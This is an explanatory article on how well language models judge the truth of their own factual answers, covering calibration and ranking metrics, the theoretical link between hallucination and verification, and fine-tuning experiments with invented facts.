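# How well language models judge the truth of their own claims

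## What it means for a model to check its own claim

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. People use these programs to look up facts, but the answers are equally fluent whether they are true or false. Researchers call the false ones hallucinations. A simple remedy is to ask the model whether its own answer is true, and keep only the answers that pass. This helps only if the model's judgments distinguish its true answers from its false ones. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about how well models do this on factual questions without a search engine or documents, partly because their tests measure different things.

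Generation is producing an answer to a question. Verification is judging whether a stated answer is true, and a self-check is verification by the model that generated the answer. The generation-verification gap is how much better a model verifies than it generates. This gap can be measured in different ways, so a reported gap means little unless the measure is named.

### From question to answer to verdict

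One example question in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010. The right answer is Michio Sugeno.

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual ways of turning those probabilities into text. The simplest is to draw a token at random in proportion to its probability, append it, and run the model again. Suppose each name is a single token and the model gives Michio Sugeno a 50% probability, Geoffrey Hinton 30% and John Hopfield 20% (the numbers are invented). Someone who asks the same question ten times will get Sugeno about five times.

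Settings outside the model change these odds. If $u_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, sampling at temperature $t$ uses

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}.$$

Setting $t = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, while $t = 0.5$ raises Sugeno's from 50% to about 66%. Nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, so a threshold of 80% would remove Hopfield. With either method, an answer is one draw from several possible answers, and a model that answers Hinton on one occasion may answer Sugeno on the next.

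Suppose the model's sampled answer was Hinton. To check it, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses a second prompt that repeats the question, gives Hinton as the proposed answer, and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The probability the model assigns to "(A)" is its score for the answer, known as P(True), so the judgment is also a next-token prediction. The prompt doesn't identify Hinton as the model's own answer, and Kadavath and colleagues note that a model in this set-up cannot distinguish tokens it wrote from tokens someone else supplied.

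The whole exchange is closed-book. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) uses this term for question answering without access to any outside source, and compares it to an exam for which the student has to memorise the material beforehand. What a model has memorised is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so a closed-book check relies on the same parameters that produced the claim. If training left no trace of the 2010 award in them, asking again will not add one. The model then has to judge the claim by its plausibility, which is a poor guide here because Hinton is a famous neural-network researcher and Rosenblatt was a pioneer of neural networks. The association that made Hinton a likely wrong answer also makes that answer seem correct when the model checks it.

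However, the second prompt includes a candidate name, which the model can match against whatever it has stored about Hinton or the prize. The model also has to choose between two labels instead of producing a name. The same model could therefore, in principle, do better on one prompt than on the other.

Researchers use three main tests of whether a model can check its own claims. In a scoring test, the model judges one of its own answers. In a choosing test, it sees several of its own answers to one question and picks the best. In a planted-falsehood test, it must accept a true statement and reject a false one that the experimenter wrote.

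### Scoring one answer

A researcher can have a model answer each of a thousand questions once and score every answer, then grade the answers against a key. The scores can be good in two separate ways.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. Wei and colleagues give the example of a perfectly calibrated model, which is right on 75% of the questions where it states 75% confidence. They describe two ways to measure a model's confidence. Researchers can ask it for a percentage, or ask it the same question 100 times and take the share of responses that give the most frequent answer. Researchers often summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

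The other is ranking, usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The curve plots the share of right answers scoring above a cut-off against the share of wrong answers scoring above it, as the cut-off moves through the range of scores (*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, 2026).

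A checker can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. For example, consider a set of ten answers, of which six are right and four are wrong. A checker that gives every answer a score of 60% is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of them are right, but its AUROC is 0.5 because tied scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. A checker that gives 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one has an AUROC of 1 but is poorly calibrated, since it gives near-certain scores to four wrong answers.

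The overconfident checker is much easier to repair. Anyone with a few graded examples can see that a score of 98% goes with wrong answers and relabel the scores, and this does not change AUROC if the scores stay in the same order. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) makes this point about replacing a stated confidence with its past hit rate, which changes the calibration but not the ranking. Relabelling cannot help the checker that gives 60% every time to separate right answers from wrong ones, because they all have the same score. Its calibration is also fragile, because 60% would be far too high on a harder set of questions where only two answers in ten were right.

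To use the scores, someone picks a cut-off for accepting or rejecting answers. The user then cares about what share of the accepted answers are true, which depends on both the checker and the share of answers that were right before the check. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the checker accepts 80% of the right ones and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. It accepts 48 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so accuracy among accepted answers is 75%, up from 60% before the check. It also rejects 12 right answers.

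On harder questions, where only 20 of the 100 answers are right, the same checker would accept 16 of the right answers and 32 of the 80 wrong ones. Accuracy among accepted answers would be 16 out of 48, or 33%.

| Right answers before the check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 48 | 16 | 75% |
| 20 of 100 | 16 | 32 | 33% |

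The checker is equally good in both rows, but the base rate, the share of answers that were right to begin with, differs. The checker accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so acceptance doubles the odds that an answer is right, from 3:2 to 3:1 in the easy case and from 1:4 to 1:2 in the hard one. For 75% of the accepted answers to the hard questions to be right, the checker would have to accept only one wrong answer in 15, rather than the current six, while still accepting 80% of the right ones. Even this comparison favors the checker, because it assumes that the acceptance rates hold steady as questions get harder, which is not guaranteed.

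### Choosing among several answers

A user who wants one good answer may prefer to sample several and have the model choose. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, sample several answers to each question and grade one chosen at random. The average grade over all questions is the generation score $S_{\text{gen}}$. They then show the model the same answers, ask it to pick the best one, and grade its pick. The average of these grades is the discrimination score $S_{\text{disc}}$. The difference $S_{\text{disc}} - S_{\text{gen}}$ is a selection gain, which compares the model's picks with random ones.

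A model choosing among its own sampled answers can do better than a random pick only on questions where some samples are right and others are wrong. Suppose that of 100 questions, 40 have only right samples, 30 have only wrong ones, and 30 have half of each. A random pick scores 55 on average and a perfect judge scores 70, so judging can add at most 15 points.

The baseline matters just as much, because a gain over one random sample can vanish when the comparison is with a majority vote. In the Rosenblatt example, a random sample is right half the time, so a model that always picks Sugeno from a large enough set of samples gains 50 percentage points. But Sugeno is also the most common answer, so a majority vote would pick it too, without asking the model to judge anything.

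Scores can do well on a test that pools answers to many questions without helping to choose among answers to the same question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, illustrate this with two questions that have ten answers each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten get a score of one. Only one answer to the hard question is right, and all ten get a score of zero. The AUROC is 0.9 across all 20 answers but 0.5 within each question, which is no better than chance, because the scores only track which question is easy. *Confidence Comes from Experience* also distinguishes the difficulty of a question from the correctness of a single attempt at it.

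A model can also choose the right answer to each question but misjudge whether individual answers are true. Suppose it scores the right answer to one question at 0.9 and the wrong answer at 0.8, and scores the right answer to a second question at 0.3 and the wrong answer at 0.2. It scores the right answer higher both times, but with a cut-off of 0.5, it accepts the wrong answer to the first question and rejects the right answer to the second.

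The rule for choosing an answer from the scores can also hide how well the scores rank the answers. Zhou and colleagues describe five answers to a question, four of which make the same mistake. The right answer gets a score of 2 and each wrong one gets 1, so the ranking is perfect. Choosing the highest-scoring answer would give the right one, but a vote weighted by the scores selects the mistake by 4 to 2.

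### Accepting truths and rejecting planted falsehoods

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) ask a model for a fact in one prompt, and in others ask it to confirm the correct statement and reject a corrupted one. These checks do not use the model's own answers. In the running example, the model should accept that Michio Sugeno won the 2010 award and reject the same sentence with another name in his place.

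A checker needs to be tested on both true and false statements, because a model that agrees with everything accepts every true statement and fails only on the false ones. Davidson and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the acceptance rate for true statements and the rejection rate for false ones. A model that always agrees scores 50%. The checker from the table scores 70%, the average of 80% and 60%, in both rows. Balanced accuracy does not account for the base rate, so a user cannot judge from it alone how far to trust an accepted answer.

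Their general formula accounts for the base rate, the share $\alpha$ of proposed statements that are false. The verifier's accuracy is its acceptance rate for true statements weighted by $1-\alpha$, plus its rejection rate for false ones weighted by $\alpha$. They then subtract the larger of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, which is the accuracy a model would get by always giving the more common verdict. On the hard questions in the table, where 80 of 100 answers are wrong, the checker gives 64 correct verdicts, while rejecting every answer would give 80.

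Test results also depend heavily on which falsehood the experimenter chooses. Davidson and colleagues give the example of France's capital, where a model can rule out "Banana" far more easily than "London". A test that uses obvious falsehoods can make a weak verifier look strong.

Even carefully written falsehoods differ from a model's own mistakes. In the example, the model named Hinton because it gave him a high probability. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may be harder to judge than options from a third party, either because they lie close to the model's boundary between valid and invalid answers or because the model is overconfident about them. True statements are also a problem, because they give the model the right answer. Jiang and colleagues observe that when a test hides the true answer among distractors, that answer is not always one the model would have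 generated. For example, a model can recognise Sugeno when an experimenter supplies the name, even if it never produces the name itself.

People bring claims to a model and ask whether they are true, and the planted-falsehood test is the natural way to study that use. It provides weaker evidence about how well a model checks its own claims.

### The question sets

Three collections of questions recur in this research. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered about 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They added documents containing the answers to test reading comprehension, but closed-book studies leave these out. SimpleQA, by Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, has 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer, and graders mark responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *When Not to Trust Language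 Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, which has about 14,000 questions built from entries in the database Wikidata. It measures the popularity of each question's subject by its Wikipedia page views.

How a question set was built determines much of its base rate. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes TriviaQA as saturated, meaning that current models answer too much of it correctly for it to tell them apart. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* reduces that set to 1,000 questions. It corrects faulty answers and removes near-duplicates (the original has 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities), along with questions that all the leading models tested could answer. A checker of fixed quality will therefore leave more false answers among those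 it accepts on SimpleQA than on TriviaQA. PopQA covers a range of base rates in one set, so a researcher can sort its questions from famous subjects to obscure ones and see how often the model was right at each level of popularity before any check.

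## Why checking a recalled fact may be no easier than recalling it

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Likewise, someone solving a Sudoku may have to try many combinations, while someone checking the solution only has to confirm that it keeps the given digits and that no digit repeats in a row, column or box. For grids of any size, solving Sudoku is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large puzzle quickly, but checking stays fast. Davidson and colleagues call this kind of gap between solving and checking computational, and distinguish it from the factual gap between recalling a fact and recognising it.

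Even then, a language model has to be able to do the check. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave four models from the Qwen-2 family 288 small Sudoku puzzles. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, produced a correct solution about 9% of the time, and keeping only the solutions it approved raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points. The three smaller models gained essentially nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that these models lacked the reasoning ability to do the check.

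A language model can't work out a person's birthday by reasoning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but more work can fix that mistake. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Checking a birthday, however, requires the same stored link between person and date as recalling it. Song and colleagues expected self-checks to add little on trivia for this reason, and their results on one set of trivia questions were consistent with that.

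Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. A model can work out a systematic fact from rules, such as that 572 is less than 120,523, even if it never appeared in the training data. What someone had for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary, because no such rules determine it. A lot of trivia is partly systematic. For example, a model can reject the claim that a composer born in 1900 won a prize in 1890 without having stored anything about the prize. The theory below deals with purely arbitrary facts.

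### The Is-It-Valid reduction

Kalai and colleagues express the relation between generating and checking as an inequality. They divide a finite set of plausible statements into valid statements $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The training text contains only valid statements, with probabilities $p$. A base model, which has been trained to predict text but not tuned further, produces each statement $x$ with probability $\hat{p}(x)$. Its generative error rate is the total probability it gives to errors, $\text{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$.

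The Is-It-Valid problem is a test of checking. Half of the test items are valid statements drawn from $p$, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from $\mathcal{E}$. The base model serves as the classifier, but nobody asks it a yes/no question. It accepts a statement if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejects it otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items it gets wrong, then

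$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The first correction, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For one person's birthday it is 1/364. The second, $\delta$, measures miscalibration only at the cut-off. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above the cut-off and the share of training text above it. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. If the two shares differed, multiplying the probabilities above the cut-off by a common factor and renormalising would lower the training loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum.

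The proof handles the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately, starting with the errors it accepts. Errors make up half the test and are all equally likely, so each one accounts for $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of it. The classifier accepts an error only if the model generates it with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is twice that share. The model therefore generates the accepted errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

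The classifier also rejects valid statements at or below the cut-off. Valid statements fill the other half of the test, so doubling the share of the test made up of these rejected statements gives the share of training text at or below the cut-off. By the definition of $\delta$, the probability the model puts there can fall short of that share by at most $\delta$. Little of this probability can go to valid statements, at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each gets at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest must go to errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

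Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in training, and a model gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies only the valid half of the test, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ equal to 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so $\delta$ is zero. The inequality then gives a generative error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, or about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

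The example also shows where the factor of two comes from. A model with no information gets half of a balanced yes/no test wrong, but it gets nearly every birthday wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for multiple-choice questions with $C$ options, where the factor is $2(1 - 1/C)$. With two options, guessing fails half the time on both answering and checking, so the factor is 1. The theorem's factor of two therefore reflects different chance levels and isn't evidence that a model has more information when it checks than when it answers.

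### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate to quantify the bound. This is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

A model can memorise facts that appear only once, but the proportion of such facts provides an estimate of how much is missing. If 200 of 1,000 randomly drawn mentions of birthdays concern people who come up only once, new people are evidently still turning up often, and about 20% of the next mentions will probably concern someone not yet in the collection. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Kalai and Vempala called it the monofact rate and applied it to hallucination in text generated without a prompt.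 The 2025 paper extends their result to questions and to answers of "I don't know".

One step in the 2025 proof concerns a birthday that is random and absent from the training data. Nothing about the trained model depends on that date, so it could just as well be drawn after training. By then the classifier's label for each of the 365 dates is fixed, so on average it will be wrong on half of a balanced test. The same argument should apply to a model that answers a yes/no question about the date, since its answer also comes from the training data alone.

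Under the full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, the generative error rate is at least the singleton rate minus three corrections. The first is the miscalibration $\delta$. The second is 2 divided by the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The third allows for sampling error and equals $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples, so it shrinks as the data grow. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is roughly 19% minus $\delta$ with a billion examples, but only about 8% minus $\delta$ with a million. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so with enough data nobody can raise the bound by much.

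Outside evidence mostly supports the pattern, although the mathematics depends on its assumptions. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that in simulations by Miao and Kearns, the novelty of the training data drove hallucination as predicted. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the basic form of Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes trivial for a large enough corpus unless they add an assumption about how probability spreads over unseen statements. The bound also explains only some hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala note that the titles of books and articles usually appear several times in training data, so invented references must have other causes, such as limited model capacity.

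### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not show that a model can judge its own answers. In the Rosenblatt example, the model only answers Sugeno, Hinton or Hopfield, each with a probability of at least 20%. Say there are 1,000 plausible wrong names, including Hinton and Hopfield. The Is-It-Valid cut-off is then 0.1%, so the classifier accepts Sugeno, Hinton and Hopfield and rejects the other 998 names. It gets 99.9% of the test right, because the test's errors are picked uniformly at random and are almost never the errors the model makes. But it is useless as a self-check, because it accepts every answer the model gives, and half of those are wrong.

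The theorem also doesn't rule out a self-check that works. Kalai and Vempala discuss studies in which models could identify their own hallucinations, and consider them consistent with their result. A model trained to predict text should produce plausible falsehoods at a certain rate even if it could recognise them afterwards. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the bound permits this because the model's output no longer resembles the training text, which makes $\delta$ large. Later tuning can move a model towards answering this way, though Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by rewarding guesses.

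If a person's birthday was not in the training data, no checker can identify which of the 365 dates is right. But a checker that detects that the person is unfamiliar can reject any date the model offers, and it will be correct 364 times out of 365. Rejecting the date would not produce a better answer, but it would stop the model from giving a false one.

Critics of the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues have mostly attacked its account of causes. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) attributes hallucination to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, rather than to incentives. This is a weak objection to the inequality, which does not depend on architecture and allows for additional errors specific to transformers. It is a stronger objection to the explanation of why hallucinations persist after tuning. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that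 Kalai and colleagues name both a missing capability and a reward for guessing as causes but do not separate them empirically. The distinction matters for self-checks because a model that has learned to guess may still have a usable signal that its answer is doubtful.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) objects that calibration does nothing about errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world. This is a serious problem for self-checks, because a model that has absorbed a false date from its training text can confidently generate the date and then confirm it just as confidently. The theorem assumes error-free training text, so it doesn't model this case, although Kalai and colleagues expect faulty data to raise error rates further.

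### Why checking might need less information

There are also reasons to expect checking to be easier, even for arbitrary facts. Davidson and colleagues cite research suggesting that people use partly distinct mechanisms to recall a name and to pick it from a list. In statistics, learning a boundary between two classes is generally easier than learning a full distribution. A verdict is also usually a choice between a couple of tokens, while an answer may take several, each of which can be wrong. The comparison with people is only suggestive, but it is possible to calculate how much less a checker needs to store.

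Naming one date out of 365 takes $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5, bits of information. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, calculate how many bits checking takes by treating a fact-checker as a memory that should accept a set of stored facts and reject all other plausible statements. If the facts are rare among the plausible statements, a checker that accepts every fact and a share $\varepsilon$ of the falsehoods needs at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per fact. For birthdays, this gives roughly the following.

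| Wrong dates the checker accepts | Bits needed per birthday |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 365 | 8.5 |

So a rough check is easier than recalling the date, but this advantage disappears as the check becomes precise enough to single out one date.

How useful a rough check is depends on where the wrong answers come from. Suppose a model has stored only the month of a birthday, and that month has 30 days. When tested on the right date and a random wrong one, it accepts the right date every time and rejects about 92% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 96%. When asked for the birthday, it picks a day within the month and is right one time in 30. The planted-falsehood test therefore shows a very large generation-verification gap. But every date the model generates falls in the right month, so it would approve all of its own answers, right or wrong.

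Guo and Li's results are also discouraging about thresholds. When a checker has limited memory and is penalised in the usual way for misplaced confidence, its best strategy is to give every fact and some falsehoods the same high score. No cut-off can then remove those falsehoods without also removing all of the facts. They trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters, and the models gave some other strings high scores that overlapped with those of the memorised ones. They also fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on ID numbers and book numbers, and it came within 14–22% of the theoretical minimum memory for its error rates.

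They conclude that any procedure ending in a cut-off on a score, including a chain of several verification steps, can accept fewer falsehoods only by rejecting more facts, unless it gets more memory. Unlike Kalai and colleagues, they count every unseen statement as false, so the errors come from compressing facts that were in the training data rather than from facts that were missing. As in the Is-It-Valid problem, though, they draw falsehoods from all plausible statements rather than from the model's own answers.

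### A model with one score

In a simple picture of self-checking, a model has a single score for each candidate answer. It generates an answer with probability equal to that score, and it checks an answer by looking up the same score.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study a formal version of this. They score each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by the model's own log-probability, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, and define "sharpening" as shifting the model toward the responses with the highest scores. They stress that sharpening cannot create information that the model does not already have. Its benefit is computational. Finding the most likely long response is NP-hard in the worst case, but scoring a given response is easy, so sampling many responses and keeping the highest-scoring one can beat the usual ways of generating text. It often did in their experiments,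 which covered a range of mostly reasoning tasks.

Short factual answers leave much less to gain, because the most likely answer is usually easy to find. Huang and colleagues prove that if one response has more than 50% probability, a model will find it by taking the most likely token at each step. Below 50%, this can fail. For example, if a model assigns 40% to Michio Sugeno, 30% to John Hopfield and 30% to John McCarthy, the most likely first word is John, so the model produces a 30% answer instead of the 40% one. A handful of samples would be enough to correct this.

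Here is how the one-score model might do on 100 questions. The numbers are invented, and they assume perfect calibration.

| Scores of the candidate answers | Questions | Right with one random sample | Right with the top-scored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 40 | 32.8 | 36 |
| 60% and 40% | 30 | 15.6 | 18 |
| Ten answers at 10% each | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 51.4 | 57 |

In the first row, a random sample is the 90% answer nine times in ten and the 10% answer otherwise, so it is right with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Picking the top-scored answer instead of a random sample adds 5.6 points overall. Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of a model's samples after filtering or reweighting by its own verdicts, minus their accuracy before, so they would count this as a positive gap. But the checker only picks the model's most likely answer,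 so the selection gain over that baseline is zero.

The same score is still useful for deciding when to abstain. If the model withholds every answer that scores below 50%, it gives 70 answers, of which 54 are right. This raises accuracy from 57% to 77% and withholds three right answers. With a cut-off of 80%, it gives 40 answers, of which 36 are right. Accuracy rises to 90%, but the model withholds 21 right answers, and it cannot use the score to identify the four wrong answers that remain. The loss of right answers can be much larger. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and finds that cutting the rate to 5% means discarding 52% of the valid answers.

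### Adding a second signal

Checking may be easier than recalling if it draws on information that generation did not use. To answer the question about the 2010 award, a model has to get from the prize to a name, but to check Sugeno, it can also start from the name and see whether it leads to the prize. The model may have learned the link in only one direction. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Berglund and others in which models that learned "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". The information used in checking still comes from the same parameters, but some of it may not have influenced the first answer.

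The toy model could also have a second signal that compares its two leading candidates and points to the right one 80% of the time, independently of the score. The signal is no help if neither candidate is right, so this example assumes that the two answers in each two-answer row cover every possibility. On the 30 questions with scores of 60% and 40%, the odds start at 3 to 2 for the top answer. If the signal points to the other answer, the odds become 3 to 8, and the model should switch. With the signal, the model would get 24 of these questions right instead of 18. The signal wouldn't help on the 30 questions where the model has learned nothing, because it would be at chance there too.

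On the 40 questions with scores of 90% and 10%, the signal is too weak to change the model's choice, but it helps find mistakes. The top answer is right 97% of the time when the signal agrees with it and 69% of the time when it disagrees. Overall, the model gets 63 questions right, six more than if it had always given its most likely answer.

Song and colleagues found some evidence that one model can supply signals that differ in this way. On grade-school maths problems, the verdicts from different checking prompts were only weakly correlated. Requiring an answer to pass several checks also tended to help. For the largest Qwen-2 model, the gap rose from 2.5 points with the best single method to 3.7 with all three combined. However, a model can produce new evidence by working out a maths answer again, whereas rechecking a birthday can only draw on what the model has stored.

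The gain also depends on the signal being strong and independent enough. If the signal always agreed with the score, the model would still get 18 of the 30 uncertain questions right. An independent signal that was right only 55% of the time would never change the model's answer either, because it would only move the model's confidence in that answer from 60% up to 65% or down to 55%.

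## Experiments that teach models new facts

Whether a model checks a fact more easily than it recalls it may depend on how well it learned the fact, which researchers can't easily control when the facts are real. Davidson and colleagues point out that developers rarely disclose all their training data. Even if they did, the data is so large that counting how often a given fact appears would be nearly impossible. Answers to yes/no questions are also hard to interpret. If a model correctly says whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year, it may have worked this out from his birth date or seen the same question online. To avoid these problems, Davidson and colleagues invent people and facts, as do Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) in *Physics of Language Models*, so that they know exactly which sentences about a fact the model saw, and how often.

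### Teaching a model about Hoibalbali

Davidson and colleagues used a language model to invent 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One of the 150 facts is that a drug named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact came with ten differently worded training sentences. The researchers then took models that could already answer questions and trained them further on these sentences, which is called fine-tuning. They used a smaller model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four open model families: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2.

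After every epoch, or pass through the training sentences, the researchers tested the model in formats absent from its training. A generation question asks for the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari. One verification question proposes the correct answer, Hoibalbali, and another proposes a wrong match that the model should reject. Each verification question has two versions, one asking whether the answer is correct and the other whether it is incorrect, so the model gains no advantage from a habit of saying "true".

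In their notation, a fact links a subject $x$ through a relation $r$ to a right answer $y^*$. The generation utility of a model $m$ is its average probability of giving that answer:

$$U_G = \mathbb{E}\left[P_m(y^* \mid x, r)\right].$$

The verification utility is the base-rate-weighted accuracy described earlier. Here $\tilde{y}$ is a plausible wrong answer, 1 stands for "accept", 0 for "reject", and $\alpha$ is again the share of proposed answers that are wrong:

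$$U_V = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\alpha)\,P_m(1 \mid x, r, y^*) + \alpha\,P_m(0 \mid x, r, \tilde{y})\right].$$

With the correction for always giving the likelier verdict, this becomes

$$U_V' = U_V - \max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha).$$

The earlier checker, which accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, has a $U_V'$ of 0.20 when half of the proposed answers are wrong, but −0.16 when 80% are wrong.

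For the invented facts, Davidson and colleagues set $\alpha$ to one half and plot verification accuracy next to generation accuracy. Guessing gives about 50% on verification and about 0% on generation, so the curves can be 50 points apart before the model has learned anything. Comparing when each curve rises above its own chance level is more informative than measuring the gap between them.

The paper also defines a version of the gap for self-checks, where the model judges its own sample. The share of wrong candidates is $1 - U_G$, and the gap is verification accuracy minus $U_G$. This version doesn't correct for trivial verdicts, so a model that answers 10% of questions correctly and rejects everything it generates would have a verification accuracy of 0.9 and a gap of 0.8 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The experiments on invented facts use planted candidates instead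 of the model's own samples.

### Learning, forgetting and updating

Verification accuracy rose before generation accuracy in all four model families and at both sizes. For a while, a model could judge statements well above chance but almost never produce the answer. More training usually closed the gap, and larger models closed it sooner, but the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 Mini still had a gap at the end of training. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, can fall steadily while the gap opens, peaks and closes, so a developer who watched only the loss would not notice the gap.

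This order fits the earlier calculation that a rough check needs less stored information than recall. However, the wrong answers in this test were easy to reject. The ones Davidson and colleagues describe in their appendix pair an invented answer with a real question, such as Hoibalbali as the cure for malaria. They chose real diseases because nobody can say for certain that an imaginary drug does not cure an imaginary disease. But a model can reject Hoibalbali using what it learned about malaria before this training. Accuracy on these questions stayed close to its starting level throughout training, so the improvement came from accepting more of the true statements. A model that had learned only to accept any pairing of two invented names would get a perfect score on this test. A harder test would propose a different invented drug from the training set as the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari.

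In the second phase, Davidson and colleagues trained the models further on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences from Wikipedia. The models' accuracy at generating the invented facts collapsed quickly, while their accuracy at verifying them fell more slowly and then levelled off. Some of this difference arises because chance accuracy is higher for verification, so it had less far to fall. But verification levelled off higher in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts, which suggests that the models retained some trace of those facts.

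Fine-tuning a model on new facts is known to make it give more false answers about other things. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reinterprets this as forgetting, and measures it by the model's accuracy on facts it knew well beforehand. If the pattern found with invented facts also holds for real ones, a model may still recognise some of the facts it can no longer produce.

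In the third phase, the researchers rewrote every training sentence about a fact with a new answer and trained the models only on the new versions. The models then generated the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to verify the answers, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. They don't find it surprising, because the training data never included a statement that the old answer was wrong, and they add that real-world news seldom includes one either.

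A model that tends to accept any pairing of invented names would produce the same result, so this finding also needs a test with a third invented answer. But the effect is probably not just an artefact, because a weaker version appeared in the same paper's tests of deployed models with real music charts.

Studies of knowledge editing, the practice of changing particular facts in a trained model, can miss this problem if they measure only what the model produces. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) counts how often an edited model still gives the outdated answer. On one benchmark this happened 9.8% of the time with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, and 1.3% of the time with the paper's own method. Neither figure would include cases where the model accepts the old answer but no longer produces it. *From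 Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses training articles that, unlike the rewritten sentences, explicitly describe the old answer as incorrect or outdated. Only a verification test could show whether models trained this way reject the old answer.

Double acceptance is mainly a problem for users who give the model an outdated claim. It affects self-checks less because the model rarely generates the old answer.

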